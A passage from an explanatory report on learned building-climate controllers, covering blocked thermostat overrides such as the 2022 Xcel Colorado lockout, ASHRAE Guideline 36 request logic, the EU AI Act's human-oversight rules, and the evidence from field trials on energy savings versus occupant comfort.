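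Preferences also change with illness, a new baby or a higher energy bill. A fixed hold expires within hours, but a learned preference with α = 0.2 still gives an old setting 33% of its original weight after five new overrides, and it doesn't change without new overrides. Mozer limited relearning by splitting the controller into one part that learned what people wanted and another that learned how the house and its equipment behaved. Only the first part had to start again for a new occupant.

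People also behave differently from season to season, so the method in CityLearn v2 requires separate override models for winter, summer and the months between. Kaspar and colleagues tested only winter. Méndez and colleagues argued in 2026 that the models used to plan demand response are still based on idealised behaviour and leave out how differently people schedule and override their thermostats. A practical compromise is to let learned preferences expire after a few months and then ask the occupants whether to keep them.

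## When an override is blocked, capped or has no effect

The designs in the previous section assume that when someone changes the thermostat, the heating or cooling changes too. Sometimes it doesn't, because a utility has locked the thermostat, a building manager has limited its range, or the central plant does not respond to requests from a single room. Such limits are often justified, but they also hide evidence that a controller is making people uncomfortable.

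### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

On 30 August 2022, as temperatures around Denver passed 90°F (32°C), about 22,000 households lost control of their thermostats for several hours (Denver7, *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). All had joined Colorado AC Rewards, a voluntary demand-response programme from the utility Xcel Energy that paid a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022), participants could normally override Xcel's settings, but not during a declared energy emergency.

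Xcel vice president Emmett Romine told Denver7 that the company had never before blocked overrides in the programme's six years. He blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, the heat and heavy use of air conditioning. Tony Talarico, who was trying to cool his partner's house in Arvada, found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). He said he had no idea this could happen. Romine replied that customers chose to join for the incentives and agreed to give up some control.

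Some customers reported on social media that indoor temperatures were as high as 88°F (31°C). A lock at 79°F doesn't fully explain this, because the air conditioner should still run whenever the room is warmer than 79°F. Those homes may have had undersized equipment, or a different setting from Talarico's.

Blocking overrides can make a large difference to the grid. Scaled up to 22,000 homes, the earlier example in which 15% of households override gives a reduction of 13 MW with locked thermostats and 6 MW without. (These are not Xcel's own figures.)

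In August 2025, Xcel issued an emergency alert when heat and a power plant outage coincided again, according to a brief from the Colorado General Assembly. On 7 August, Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to save electricity from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m., partly by setting thermostats to 78°F or higher, but any household could ignore the request.

KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) reports that Xcel's AC Rewards program stopped a Colorado woman from setting her thermostat below 79°F while the grid was under stress. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) describes her video of the thermostat's warning. One video can't show how many homes were affected, but it suggests that Xcel kept the power to lock thermostats after the complaints of 2022.

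A lockout also distorts the data. If the log records only successful setpoint changes, it will contain no overrides from the 22,000 homes, as if their occupants had all accepted 79°F. Anyone training a model on such records should exclude locked periods or, better, log the failed attempts.

### Dials that do little

Most thermostat sliders in the San Diego office building that Balaji and colleagues studied had a total range of 2°F (1.1°C), about a third of the difference clothing alone made in the earlier PMV calculation. A manager may still prefer a narrow range, since a wide one lets whoever is nearest the thermostat set the temperature for everyone in the zone.

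Automatic expiry can also wear people down. The weekend button on the same thermostats gives two hours per press, so someone working eight hours on a Saturday would have to press it four times.

A working dial can also have no effect, as in the cold room in that building where the occupant had already chosen the maximum setting. Building engineers also report dummy thermostats, connected to nothing and installed to satisfy people who complain, though the evidence for how common they are is mostly anecdotal. An occupant can't easily tell a dummy from a real thermostat whose valve is already fully open, and may stop trying to adjust either one.

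### How Guideline 36 counts requests

Zones served by the same air handler share its air temperature and pressure, so no single thermostat can set them. ASHRAE's Guideline 36 adjusts these shared setpoints with the trim-and-respond logic mentioned in the first section. Each zone that is short of cooling or air sends "requests", and the air handler's software repeats four steps, typically every two minutes:

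1. Multiply each zone's requests by that zone's weight and add them up to get R.
2. Compare R with I, the number of requests to ignore.
3. If R is no larger than I, "trim" the setpoint by a small step that saves energy.
4. If R is larger than I, "respond" by moving the setpoint the other way by (R − I) × the response step, up to a maximum.

ASHRAE (2019) gives an example for the air pressure in a duct. The pressure starts at 120 Pa, and the logic ignores two requests. It trims by 10 Pa or responds with 15 Pa for each further request, up to 37 Pa:

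| Time | Requests | Change (Pa) | New setpoint (Pa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:02 | 1 | −10 | 110 |
| 12:04 | 2 | −10 | 100 |
| 12:06 | 3 | +15 | 115 |
| 12:08 | 4 | +30 | 145 |
| 12:10 | 6 | +37 | 182 |
| 12:12 | 3 | +15 | 197 |
| 12:14 | 0 | −10 | 187 |

The fan therefore uses less and less energy until enough zones run short of air.

Under an amendment by ASHRAE (2024), a zone sends one request for colder air when its cooling signal passes 95% of the maximum. It sends two if the room has also been more than 2°C above its cooling setpoint for two minutes, and three if the gap is more than 3°C. Three is the maximum, so a zone 8°C above its setpoint sends no more requests than one 4°C above.

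An override can delay the stronger requests. After a setpoint change, the zone waits nine minutes for each degree Celsius between the room temperature and the new setpoint, up to 30 minutes, before it can send more than one request. If someone lowers the setpoint to 23°C in a 26°C room, the zone waits 27 minutes. Without the delay, every large setpoint change would immediately count as severe discomfort.

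### How other rooms outvote a warm one

The guideline's default number of ignored requests used to be two. Designers seldom changed it, which could waste energy in large systems, so ASHRAE (2024) replaced it with 10% of the zones, rounded to the nearest whole number. For critical zones, the number should be zero.

Suppose an air handler serves 40 zones. One room is 4°C too warm and sends three requests, while the other 39 send none. For the temperature of the supply air, the guideline suggests trimming by +0.1°C and responding with −0.2°C per request, up to −0.6°C:

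| Setting | Weighted requests | Ignored | Change every two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current default | 3 | 4 | +0.1°C |
| Default before 2024 | 3 | 2 | −0.2°C |
| Current default, room weight of 2 | 6 | 4 | −0.4°C |
| Critical zone, nothing ignored | 3 | 0 | −0.6°C |

Under the current default, the supply air gets warmer even though the room's cooling request is at its maximum. After an hour it could be 3°C warmer. If it warms from 13°C to 16°C, the same airflow removes about 21% less heat from a room at 27°C. The warming stops when the air reaches its upper temperature limit or when other zones start sending requests. The full effect occurs only in cool weather because, under the guideline, the supply temperature falls as it gets hotter outside.

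Because of the rounding, a room with the normal weight cannot change the shared setpoint in a system with 26 or more zones unless at least one other zone also sends requests.

### Faulty rooms and muted rooms

Designers ignore some requests because a single "rogue" zone can otherwise keep the shared setpoint at its limit and prevent any savings, as ASHRAE (2023) explains. If a zone's broken sensor read 5°C too high and no requests were ignored, that zone's three requests would drive the supply air to its coldest setting and hold it there. The other 39 zones would then have to reheat the air or be too cold.

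Rooms can also send false requests because of a mistake in the logic. During morning warm-up, a room that was already comfortable could send three requests for hotter water while its hot-water valve was closed. The ASHRAE amendment fixed this by requiring the valve to be more than 95% open before the room can send these requests.

To find rogue zones, the guideline calls for recording the percentage of operating hours in which each zone has an active request. Once a zone has run for more than 40 hours, an alarm is raised if this figure stays above 70% for an hour. The record includes requests that the air handler did not act on because too few other zones made them, whereas a locked thermostat may leave no evidence that an occupant tried to change the setting.

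A high percentage doesn't show whether the sensor is broken or the room really is too hot. An operator can set the room's weight to zero, which removes its requests from the total and turns off its alarm. This is a reasonable temporary fix for a broken sensor, but if the room really is too hot, the system will ignore the problem and raise no alarm. It would be better to check the room with a separate thermometer first and give every zero weight an expiry date.

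The default weight of 1 is also the same regardless of how many people are in a zone. A meeting room with 20 people and an office with one person have equal influence unless somebody changes the weights. A learned controller that weights all zones equally has the same problem, as with the crowded Zone 6 described earlier.

### Overrides that nobody cancels

Operators' own overrides can last too long. Suppose an engineer sets a fan to full speed during a heatwave and forgets to return it to automatic control. If 70% speed would be enough for the rest of the year, then by the cube rule given earlier, the fan uses almost three times the power it needs. The rooms get plenty of air, so nobody complains.

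Like an equipment lockout, a forgotten override can mislead a learned controller if the log stores the commanded fan speed instead of the actual one.

An automatic expiry time solves this for most comfort settings. Letting an override expire would be dangerous when an engineer has switched off equipment for repair, so those overrides should stay in force until a named person releases them. Regular reminders would keep people from forgetting them.

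### When a limit is justified

Strict limits on overrides are most justified during a power shortage. If voluntary reductions aren't enough, the remaining option may be rotating blackouts, which switch off everyone's air conditioning, even for people who never joined a programme. Holding 22,000 homes at 79°F for a few hours is much milder. In shared offices, limits keep whoever uses the thermostat most from imposing their preference on colleagues, and expiry times keep an override made on one hot afternoon from wasting energy for years.

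A working control matters because the person using it may be responding to a need that the system doesn't measure. A thermostat measures temperature and perhaps movement, but it can't detect a heart condition, a newborn baby or medicine that spoils in the heat.

Enrolment figures also overstate consent. A household enrolled in AC Rewards for all six years would have received up to about $250 and experienced one lockout. Many people would accept that if they understood the terms, but Talarico said he hadn't. One person's enrolment also binds partners, children and guests.

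A lock seems defensible in a rare emergency if the utility explains it prominently before people join and exempts anyone with a medical need. The thermostat could also release the lock when the room passes a chosen temperature, such as 82°F (28°C). Releasing the lock wouldn't help a home whose air conditioner was already running at full power, so vulnerable people would still need somewhere cool to go.

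### What standards and European law require

ASHRAE's standards are voluntary unless a government adopts them. Its comfort standard, Standard 55, classifies spaces by how much control occupants have. At level 1, each person has at least two means of control, such as a thermostat and a fan. At level 5, they have none. Because level 5 is an accepted classification, the standard doesn't entitle every office worker to a thermostat. However, it allows faster air movement only where occupants can control it.

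Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, and the overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output and stop the system. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of heating and in critical digital infrastructure. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

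Few building controllers are likely to qualify as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "supply of heating" as district heating and cooling, which excludes home heat pumps and office boilers. The guidelines also cover data-centre services. In both sectors, the rules apply only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity and the AI system is a safety component.

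A controller whose only purpose is to save energy would normally fail the second test, because the amended Act excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that could leave a whole district without heat in January might therefore pass, however its developer describes it. Under the draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, it also matters whether a backup could prevent the harm. A cooling controller with independent limits and an automatic fallback, like those at Google's data centres, is probably outside the rules. The European Commission lists a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as a high-risk example but doesn't mention cooling.

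The draft lists demand response as an electricity service, so AI that locks thermostats in an emergency could be covered if it performs a safety function for a designated company. Systems in service before the duties apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

Even where Article 14 applies, it gives the power to intervene to people the operator assigns to oversee the system, so a tenant on a district heating network would gain no right to override the system.

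## What trials in occupied buildings show about savings and comfort

A household can cut its heating bill by accepting a colder house, so a trial of a learned controller has to show how much energy the controller saved beyond what turning down the thermostat would have saved. Mulayim and colleagues made the first direct comparison of MPC and RL in an occupied home, running each controller for about a month in the Indiana house described earlier.

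### One house in two winters

In the winter of 2022–23, the team alternated between MPC and a constant thermostat setting (the baseline) in the 208 m² house. RL ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. After discarding days with missing data or less than 20 hours under one controller, the researchers had 65 baseline days, 23 MPC days and 23 RL days.

RL had no baseline days in its own winter. The comparison therefore assumes that the house, the equipment and the occupants' habits stayed the same for two years. Correcting for weather cannot remove the effect of changes in any of these.

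To make the weather correction, the team fitted a straight line to the daily electricity use E under each controller:

E = β(x − x₀)

Here x is the day's average outdoor temperature, x₀ is the temperature above which the house needs no heating (9.78°C), and β is the change in daily electricity use per degree. All three lines share the same x₀, so the saving is the same percentage in any weather:

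saving = 1 − β_controller / β_baseline

The slopes were −5.25 kWh per °C for the baseline, −4.29 for MPC and −4.14 for RL. MPC saved an estimated 18.1% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%) and RL an estimated 20.9% (2.6% to 38.4%), so either controller could have saved very little or a great deal. The trial also doesn't show which saved more, because the interval for their difference runs from RL saving 25 percentage points more to MPC saving 20 points more.

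Even these intervals may be too narrow. They appear to treat x₀ as known exactly, and they treat each day as independent, although a house that ends Monday cold needs more heat on Tuesday. They also do not account for any changes between the two winters.

### How much of the saving came from a colder house

The occupants scheduled 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C the rest of the day, an average of 19.5°C. Indoor temperature averaged 19.9°C under the baseline, 19.1°C under MPC and 18.3°C under RL, so the baseline was warmer on average than the occupants had requested and both controllers were colder.

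Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation with x as the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, so that energy saved by letting the house get colder did not count. The saving fell to 11.3% for MPC (interval 7.3% to 15.2%) and 8.0% for RL (4.1% to 11.9%). MPC now saved more than RL, though the difference was still not statistically significant.

The second set of lines can also be used to estimate what an ordinary thermostat would have used at the controllers' lower temperatures. For a day averaging 0°C outdoors, the fitted lines give:

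| Control | Indoor temperature | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|
| Constant setting | 19.9°C | 51.6 kWh |
| Constant setting, turned down | 19.1°C | 47.5 kWh |
| MPC | 19.1°C | 42.2 kWh |
| Constant setting, turned down further | 18.3°C | 43.5 kWh |
| RL | 18.3°C | 40.0 kWh |

RL used 11.6 kWh a day less than the baseline, but turning an ordinary thermostat down by 1.6°C would have saved about 8.1 kWh, or 70% as much. For MPC, the colder house accounts for 4.1 of the 9.4 kWh saved, or about 43%. RL saved 2.2 kWh a day more than MPC, worth 33 cents at the team's price of $0.15 per kWh, but kept the house 0.8°C colder. These figures are rough because they combine averages from different days.

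Both controllers look somewhat better against the constant baseline than they would against a programmable thermostat. The same line suggests that a programmable thermostat that followed the occupants' schedule exactly would have used about 4% less than the baseline, as long as the morning warm-up did not trigger the backup heaters.

Avoiding backup heat probably explains part of the remaining saving. On one cold day, the backup heaters came on three times under the baseline and once under each of the other controllers. On a milder day, the RL controller raised the setpoint from 18°C to 19.5°C at 6 a.m. and to 20°C later, so the heat pump could warm the house without backup heat.

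### A fixed price and an adaptive one

Both objectives penalized each kelvin-hour (K h) of deviation from the occupants' target temperature. Every 12 hours, the MPC controller tested a range of penalties in its model of the house and picked the lowest one that kept the predicted average PPD below 10%. It then multiplied that penalty by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. The low night factor reduced the penalty for exceeding the 18°C target, so the controller could start warming the house before morning.

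The average PPD under MPC was 9.9%, just under the limit set for the controller. This limit resembles the Kelvin-hour budgets that Shi and Jones tested, except that it applied to predicted dissatisfaction.

The RL controller could not choose its price this way. Its reward affected its actions only through gradual updates to its internal cost, so trying a new price would not immediately change the plan or show what PPD that price would produce. The team therefore tried values in simulation and fixed the price at $3 per K h. They suggest that this simplification affected the balance between comfort and cost, and they attribute the cold house in very cold weather to an objective that prioritized saving energy.

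The penalty of $3 per K h makes that explanation unconvincing. By the baseline's fitted line, keeping the house one degree warmer took 5.1 kWh a day, or 0.21 kWh per K h, which cost about 3 cents. The penalty for a cold house was therefore nearly a hundred times the usual cost of preventing it. The reward also included a charge of $0.80 per kW for the day's highest power, but an extra 5 kW of backup heat would add only $4, compared with a $72 penalty for a house one degree too cold all day. A perfect optimiser of this reward would have kept the house close to its target, so by the test used earlier for misspecified objectives, the cold house looks mainly like a training failure.

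The controller's weights support this interpretation. The weight on temperature started near zero, rose to about one on the first day and was still increasing when the trial ended. The month's average therefore combines results from several versions of the controller, and a later version might have kept the house warmer and saved less.

The thermostat may also have contributed. Both controllers planned with the temperature in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor and often stopped the heating early. A separate rule blocked setpoints below 17°C under both controllers, which limited how cold the house could get while RL was learning.

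### Complaints at the preferred temperature

Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the RL month. The first report came on the second day, after the indoor temperature had dropped. The others came on 13 and 15 February, when it was −11°C and 0°C outside. Both times the setpoint and the measured indoor temperature were 18°C, which matched the occupants' schedule.

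The objective counted no discomfort at those moments, so more training would not have led the controller to avoid them. The occupants may have wanted more warmth than their schedule said. A room far from the return duct may have been colder than 18°C, or the walls may have been colder than usual after days of reduced heating. The trial data do not show which of these causes applied, but a controller that treated the two reports as evidence about the schedule could at least have prompted the occupants to say whether it should change.

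Mulayim and colleagues describe comfort under MPC as acceptable, but they do not report how many surveys occupants submitted in that period, so the three complaints cannot be compared with a total. Average PPD was 7.3% for the baseline, 9.9% for MPC and 13.5% for RL. These figures add little to the temperature readings because the team assumed constant clothing and activity, so PPD depended only on temperature. The paper also does not report how often occupants overrode the thermostat.

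### What 206 field tests add up to

Results from one house may not be typical. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers that described 206 field tests of MPC and RL, and judged that 71% of the papers used protocols that could produce unreliable savings. They kept a test only if it had a measured baseline instead of a simulated one, covered a whole building or a large part of one, and lasted at least seven days. That left 53 tests. They then weighted each result by the length of the test:

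average saving = Σ(saving × duration) / Σ(duration)

Energy savings averaged 22% across 16 tests in homes and 15% across 24 tests in commercial buildings. Cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These averages are weighted by test length, so a ten-week test counts ten times as much as a one-week test.

The three requirements made a large difference. This table gives the average energy savings before each filter removed the weaker group, applying the filters in order from top to bottom:

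| Comparison | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline / simulated baseline | 23% / 34% | 17% / 23% |
| Whole building / part of a building | 23% / 25% | 13% / 27% |
| Seven days or more / less than seven days | 22% / 57% | 15% / 41% |

The figures for short tests come from only four tests of each type. The paper's text describes the 57% and 22% as cost savings, but its chart shows them as energy savings, with cost savings of 42% and 16%. The gap between wholly and partly controlled commercial buildings was statistically significant, but the tests also differed in climate, equipment and design, so the protocol may not explain the whole gap.

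Simulated baselines are a problem because the model's error is often as large as the 10–20% saving being measured. Researchers also tune these models by hand. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that hand tuning can unintentionally make the baseline look worse, and that impressive savings are easier to publish.

### Why partly controlled buildings and short tests inflate savings

Heat from neighbouring rooms can make a partly controlled building look more efficient than it is. Suppose it is 0°C outside and two identical rooms share a wall. Each room loses 0.1 kW to the outdoors per degree of temperature difference, and the wall passes heat between the rooms at the same rate. At 21°C, each room needs 2.1 kW of heat. If a learned controller lowers the first room to 18°C while the second stays at 21°C, the first loses 1.8 kW to the outdoors but gains 0.3 kW from its neighbour, so it needs 1.5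 kW. A meter on that room would show a 29% saving.

The second room has to replace the 0.3 kW it loses through the wall, so its heating rises to 2.4 kW. The building's total falls from 4.2 to 3.9 kW, a saving of 7%. Half of the apparent 0.6 kW saving was heat supplied by the second room, and the rest came from keeping the first room colder.

In a short test, the learned controller can instead use heat that the previous controller stored in the building. A one-day score rewards this, as an earlier section described, and alternating controllers can make the error larger. Suppose the British home from earlier examples switches controllers every day while it is 5°C outside. The ordinary thermostat holds 21°C, and the learned controller lets the temperature fall steadily from 21°C to 20°C during its day.

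The learned controller needs 71.6 kWh of heat because the house supplies another 6.5 kWh from storage. The next day, the thermostat has to replace that stored heat, so it needs 87.1 kWh instead of its usual 80.6. Comparing the two days gives a saving of 18%. After accounting for the stored heat, the saving is 2.5 kWh, or 3%, all of it from keeping the house colder. If each controller ran continuously for a month, one such handover would hardly affect the comparison.

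None of the three filters excludes savings that come from reduced comfort. The Indiana trial had a measured baseline, covered the whole house and lasted long enough, yet most of the saving under RL came from keeping the house colder. An unknown share of the 22% and 15% average savings may therefore also come from reduced comfort.

The average for homes also includes no RL tests. The review found only three in homes, which lasted three, five and five days, so the seven-day filter removed all of them. Mulayim and colleagues list one later test, a 30-day trial in a residential module of a Swiss demonstration building, with reported energy savings of 26–32% and no loss of comfort. The module is part of a larger building, so heat from adjacent spaces could have affected the results there too.

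Installation costs also affect whether these savings are worthwhile, but only 13 of the 104 papers gave any information about them. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take about nine engineer-days for their MPC controller and six for RL. One engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, which they equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home. Their RL controller also lost about seven days to five failures of outside software or measurement systems, each of which took half a day to two days of work to fix.

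### Automated price response in Ontario

Randomised trials avoid comparing different winters because the treated and untreated homes experience the same weather. Two large trials tested smart thermostats rather than RL or MPC, but both measured how people responded when software could change their heating or cooling.

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied 2,133 ecobee thermostats in Ontario in summer 2019. All the households in the study already had smart thermostats, and most households in the province paid more for electricity when demand was high. In August, ecobee invited 1,319 of the study households, chosen at random, to try its eco+ software, and the other 814 received no invitation. The software could raise the cooling setpoint by 1–4°F between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., when electricity was most expensive.

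Many invited households never supplied the tariff information that the feature needed. On average, the invitation increased use of the feature by 24 percentage points. Air-conditioning compressors in all the invited homes ran 1.73 fewer minutes per hour during the expensive period, so the effect in the homes that used the feature because of the invitation was about

1.73 / 0.24 = 7.2 minutes per hour

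That was an 88% reduction. The average setpoint rose by 1.7°F (0.9°C), and the homes saved an estimated 1.6–2.2 kWh per weekday, worth 22–29 Canadian cents. The researchers had no electricity bills for these homes, so they used compressor run-time and typical air-conditioner efficiency to calculate the energy saving.

The study also measured discomfort as the difference between the indoor temperature and the household's usual July setting, counting only hours when a motion sensor detected somebody at home. Run-time fell by about the same amount in all homes, but only the third of households that were home most often had a significant increase in discomfort. They spent the day about 0.5–0.6°F (0.3°C) further from their preferred temperature. For the other two-thirds, the software saved energy mainly by not cooling empty homes. Because motion sensors miss some people, the true discomfort may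 have been somewhat higher.

People overrode their thermostats during the expensive period on about 5% of summer days. When they did, the change in setpoint disappeared, but overrides were too rare to affect the average saving much. The 5% figure covers all the homes in the study, including those without the feature, so it doesn't measure how often people rejected the automation. It also excludes days when somebody had already set a fixed temperature by 10 a.m.

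Few people switched the feature off permanently. Of 1,151 enrolled households, 76 later moved the eco+ setting to its lowest level, which disables the feature, and about 100 others had chosen that level from the start.

### Free thermostats in California

In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) found no significant overall saving from an earlier smart thermostat. In two experiments in California in 2012 and 2013, they offered a random half of about 1,380 households a free, professionally installed Honeywell thermostat. The others kept their existing thermostats. About 73% of the households offered the new thermostat had it installed.

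Over 18 months, the thermostats reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.7%, but neither change was statistically different from zero. Engineering estimates for similar homes had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The paper's standard errors give a 95% interval for electricity from a saving of about 3.9% to an increase of 3.7%, so the experiment cannot rule out the predicted electricity saving, although the paper says some of its estimates rule it out. The experiment does rule out the predicted gas saving.

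In the 372 homes with thermostat records, people chose fairly economical schedules but changed the setting by hand about 1.7 times a day, usually in the direction that used more energy. Brandon and colleagues conclude that these overrides undid the savings. Homes whose owners scheduled economical settings used 8–19% less gas than the control group, but not less electricity.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the overall result. The researchers could not see how people in the control group adjusted their old thermostats, so nobody knows whether the new ones led to more manual changes. People who choose economical settings may have used less gas anyway, and the researchers warn against treating the comparison between them and other users as causal.

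### Why the two studies differ

In the California study, people received a new thermostat and chose how to program it. In the Ontario study, everyone already had a smart thermostat, and the software raised the setpoint. An owner who replaces an old thermostat but keeps the same temperatures has little reason to expect energy use to fall.

Another difference, Blonz and colleagues note, is that the Californian households paid the same price for electricity at all hours, while the Ontario software responded to a price that changed during the day. On 18 days when the Californian utility asked its customers to save electricity, the homes with smart thermostats did use about 4% less than the others. This suggests the thermostats could help when people had a particular reason to cut back.

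The two studies measured different things, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. The Ontario study measured compressor run-time on weekdays in August and September, among people who accepted the software. The California study measured all of a home's electricity and gas use year-round, so even a large reduction in cooling would have been a small share of the total. The override counts are not comparable either, because the figure of 1.7 a day includes manual changes in both directions at any hour, while the Ontario figure includes only reductions in the cooling setpoint from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m.

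The Ontario study is the closer comparison for a learned controller because software chose the setpoints. It suggests that people will tolerate modest changes, especially when they are out. However, the changes came from a published setting that owners could adjust, and the results do not show how people would respond to a controller that keeps changing its behaviour as it learns.

### Field trials from 2026

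The Madrid trial by Manjavacas and colleagues used a controller that had finished learning in simulation. Its policy did not change during the test, so the results are for a single controller, which avoids one difficulty of the Indiana experiment. Temperatures stayed within the set comfort limits, but the two-week trial gave no count of compressor starts. Five of the seven authors work for Georg Fischer, a heating company, and the paper describes the controller as commercial.

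Shi and Jones tested their controller in a Swiss house in runs of six days each. These runs could show whether the controller kept to its discomfort budget, but they were too short to meet the review's standard for measuring savings, which is at least seven days.

Of these three teams, only Mulayim and colleagues are known to have published a count of complaints, and their paper gives no figures for overrides or equipment wear. Without those figures, a trial can fail to show that a controller reaches the right average temperature only because occupants keep correcting it, or that it saves electricity by starting the compressor more often.

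### What a trial should measure

A trial can separate efficiency from reduced service if it records what people asked for, what they received and how much energy the whole building used. The most useful measurements are:

| Measurement | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Electricity and fuel for the whole building, including backup heat | Energy use that moved to another room or machine |
| Temperature in each occupied room | Savings from colder or hotter rooms |
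| Occupancy | Savings from rooms that nobody was using |
| Humidity, carbon dioxide and airflow | Savings from poorer air |
| The occupant's request, the controller's command and the setting that the equipment used | Overrides, lockouts and failed commands |
| Attempts to change the setting, including blocked ones | Discomfort that a lock would hide |
| Compressor starts and running hours | Savings that wear out equipment |

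The best baseline is a conventional thermostat that follows the occupants' current schedule. A second thermostat, set to the learned controller's average temperature, is also a useful baseline. If it saves nearly as much energy as the learned controller, most of the savings come from accepting a different temperature, and the household can get them without new software.

Researchers should switch between these options in random order within the same season. Each period should last at least a week, and the analysis should leave out the first day or two, while the walls and floors adjust. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing the learned controller for a month or longer. Researchers should report savings both at equal outdoor temperature and at equal indoor temperature, with confidence intervals for each. Only 9% of the papers Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed gave confidence intervals for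 savings.

A single house is rarely enough to compare two good controllers. At equal indoor temperature, the estimated difference between MPC and RL in Indiana was 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points from 23 days with each controller. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would need roughly 140 days per controller. Testing both in one house would take more than one winter. Spreading the test over many homes would be better, and would also show how much the results vary between households.

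Researchers can reach people who never complain by asking occupants at random times whether they would like the room warmer, cooler or unchanged. They should ask equally often under every controller, preferably without telling occupants which one is running. In Indiana, asking this during the baseline and MPC periods would have shown whether the occupants were also cold at 18°C before RL control began.
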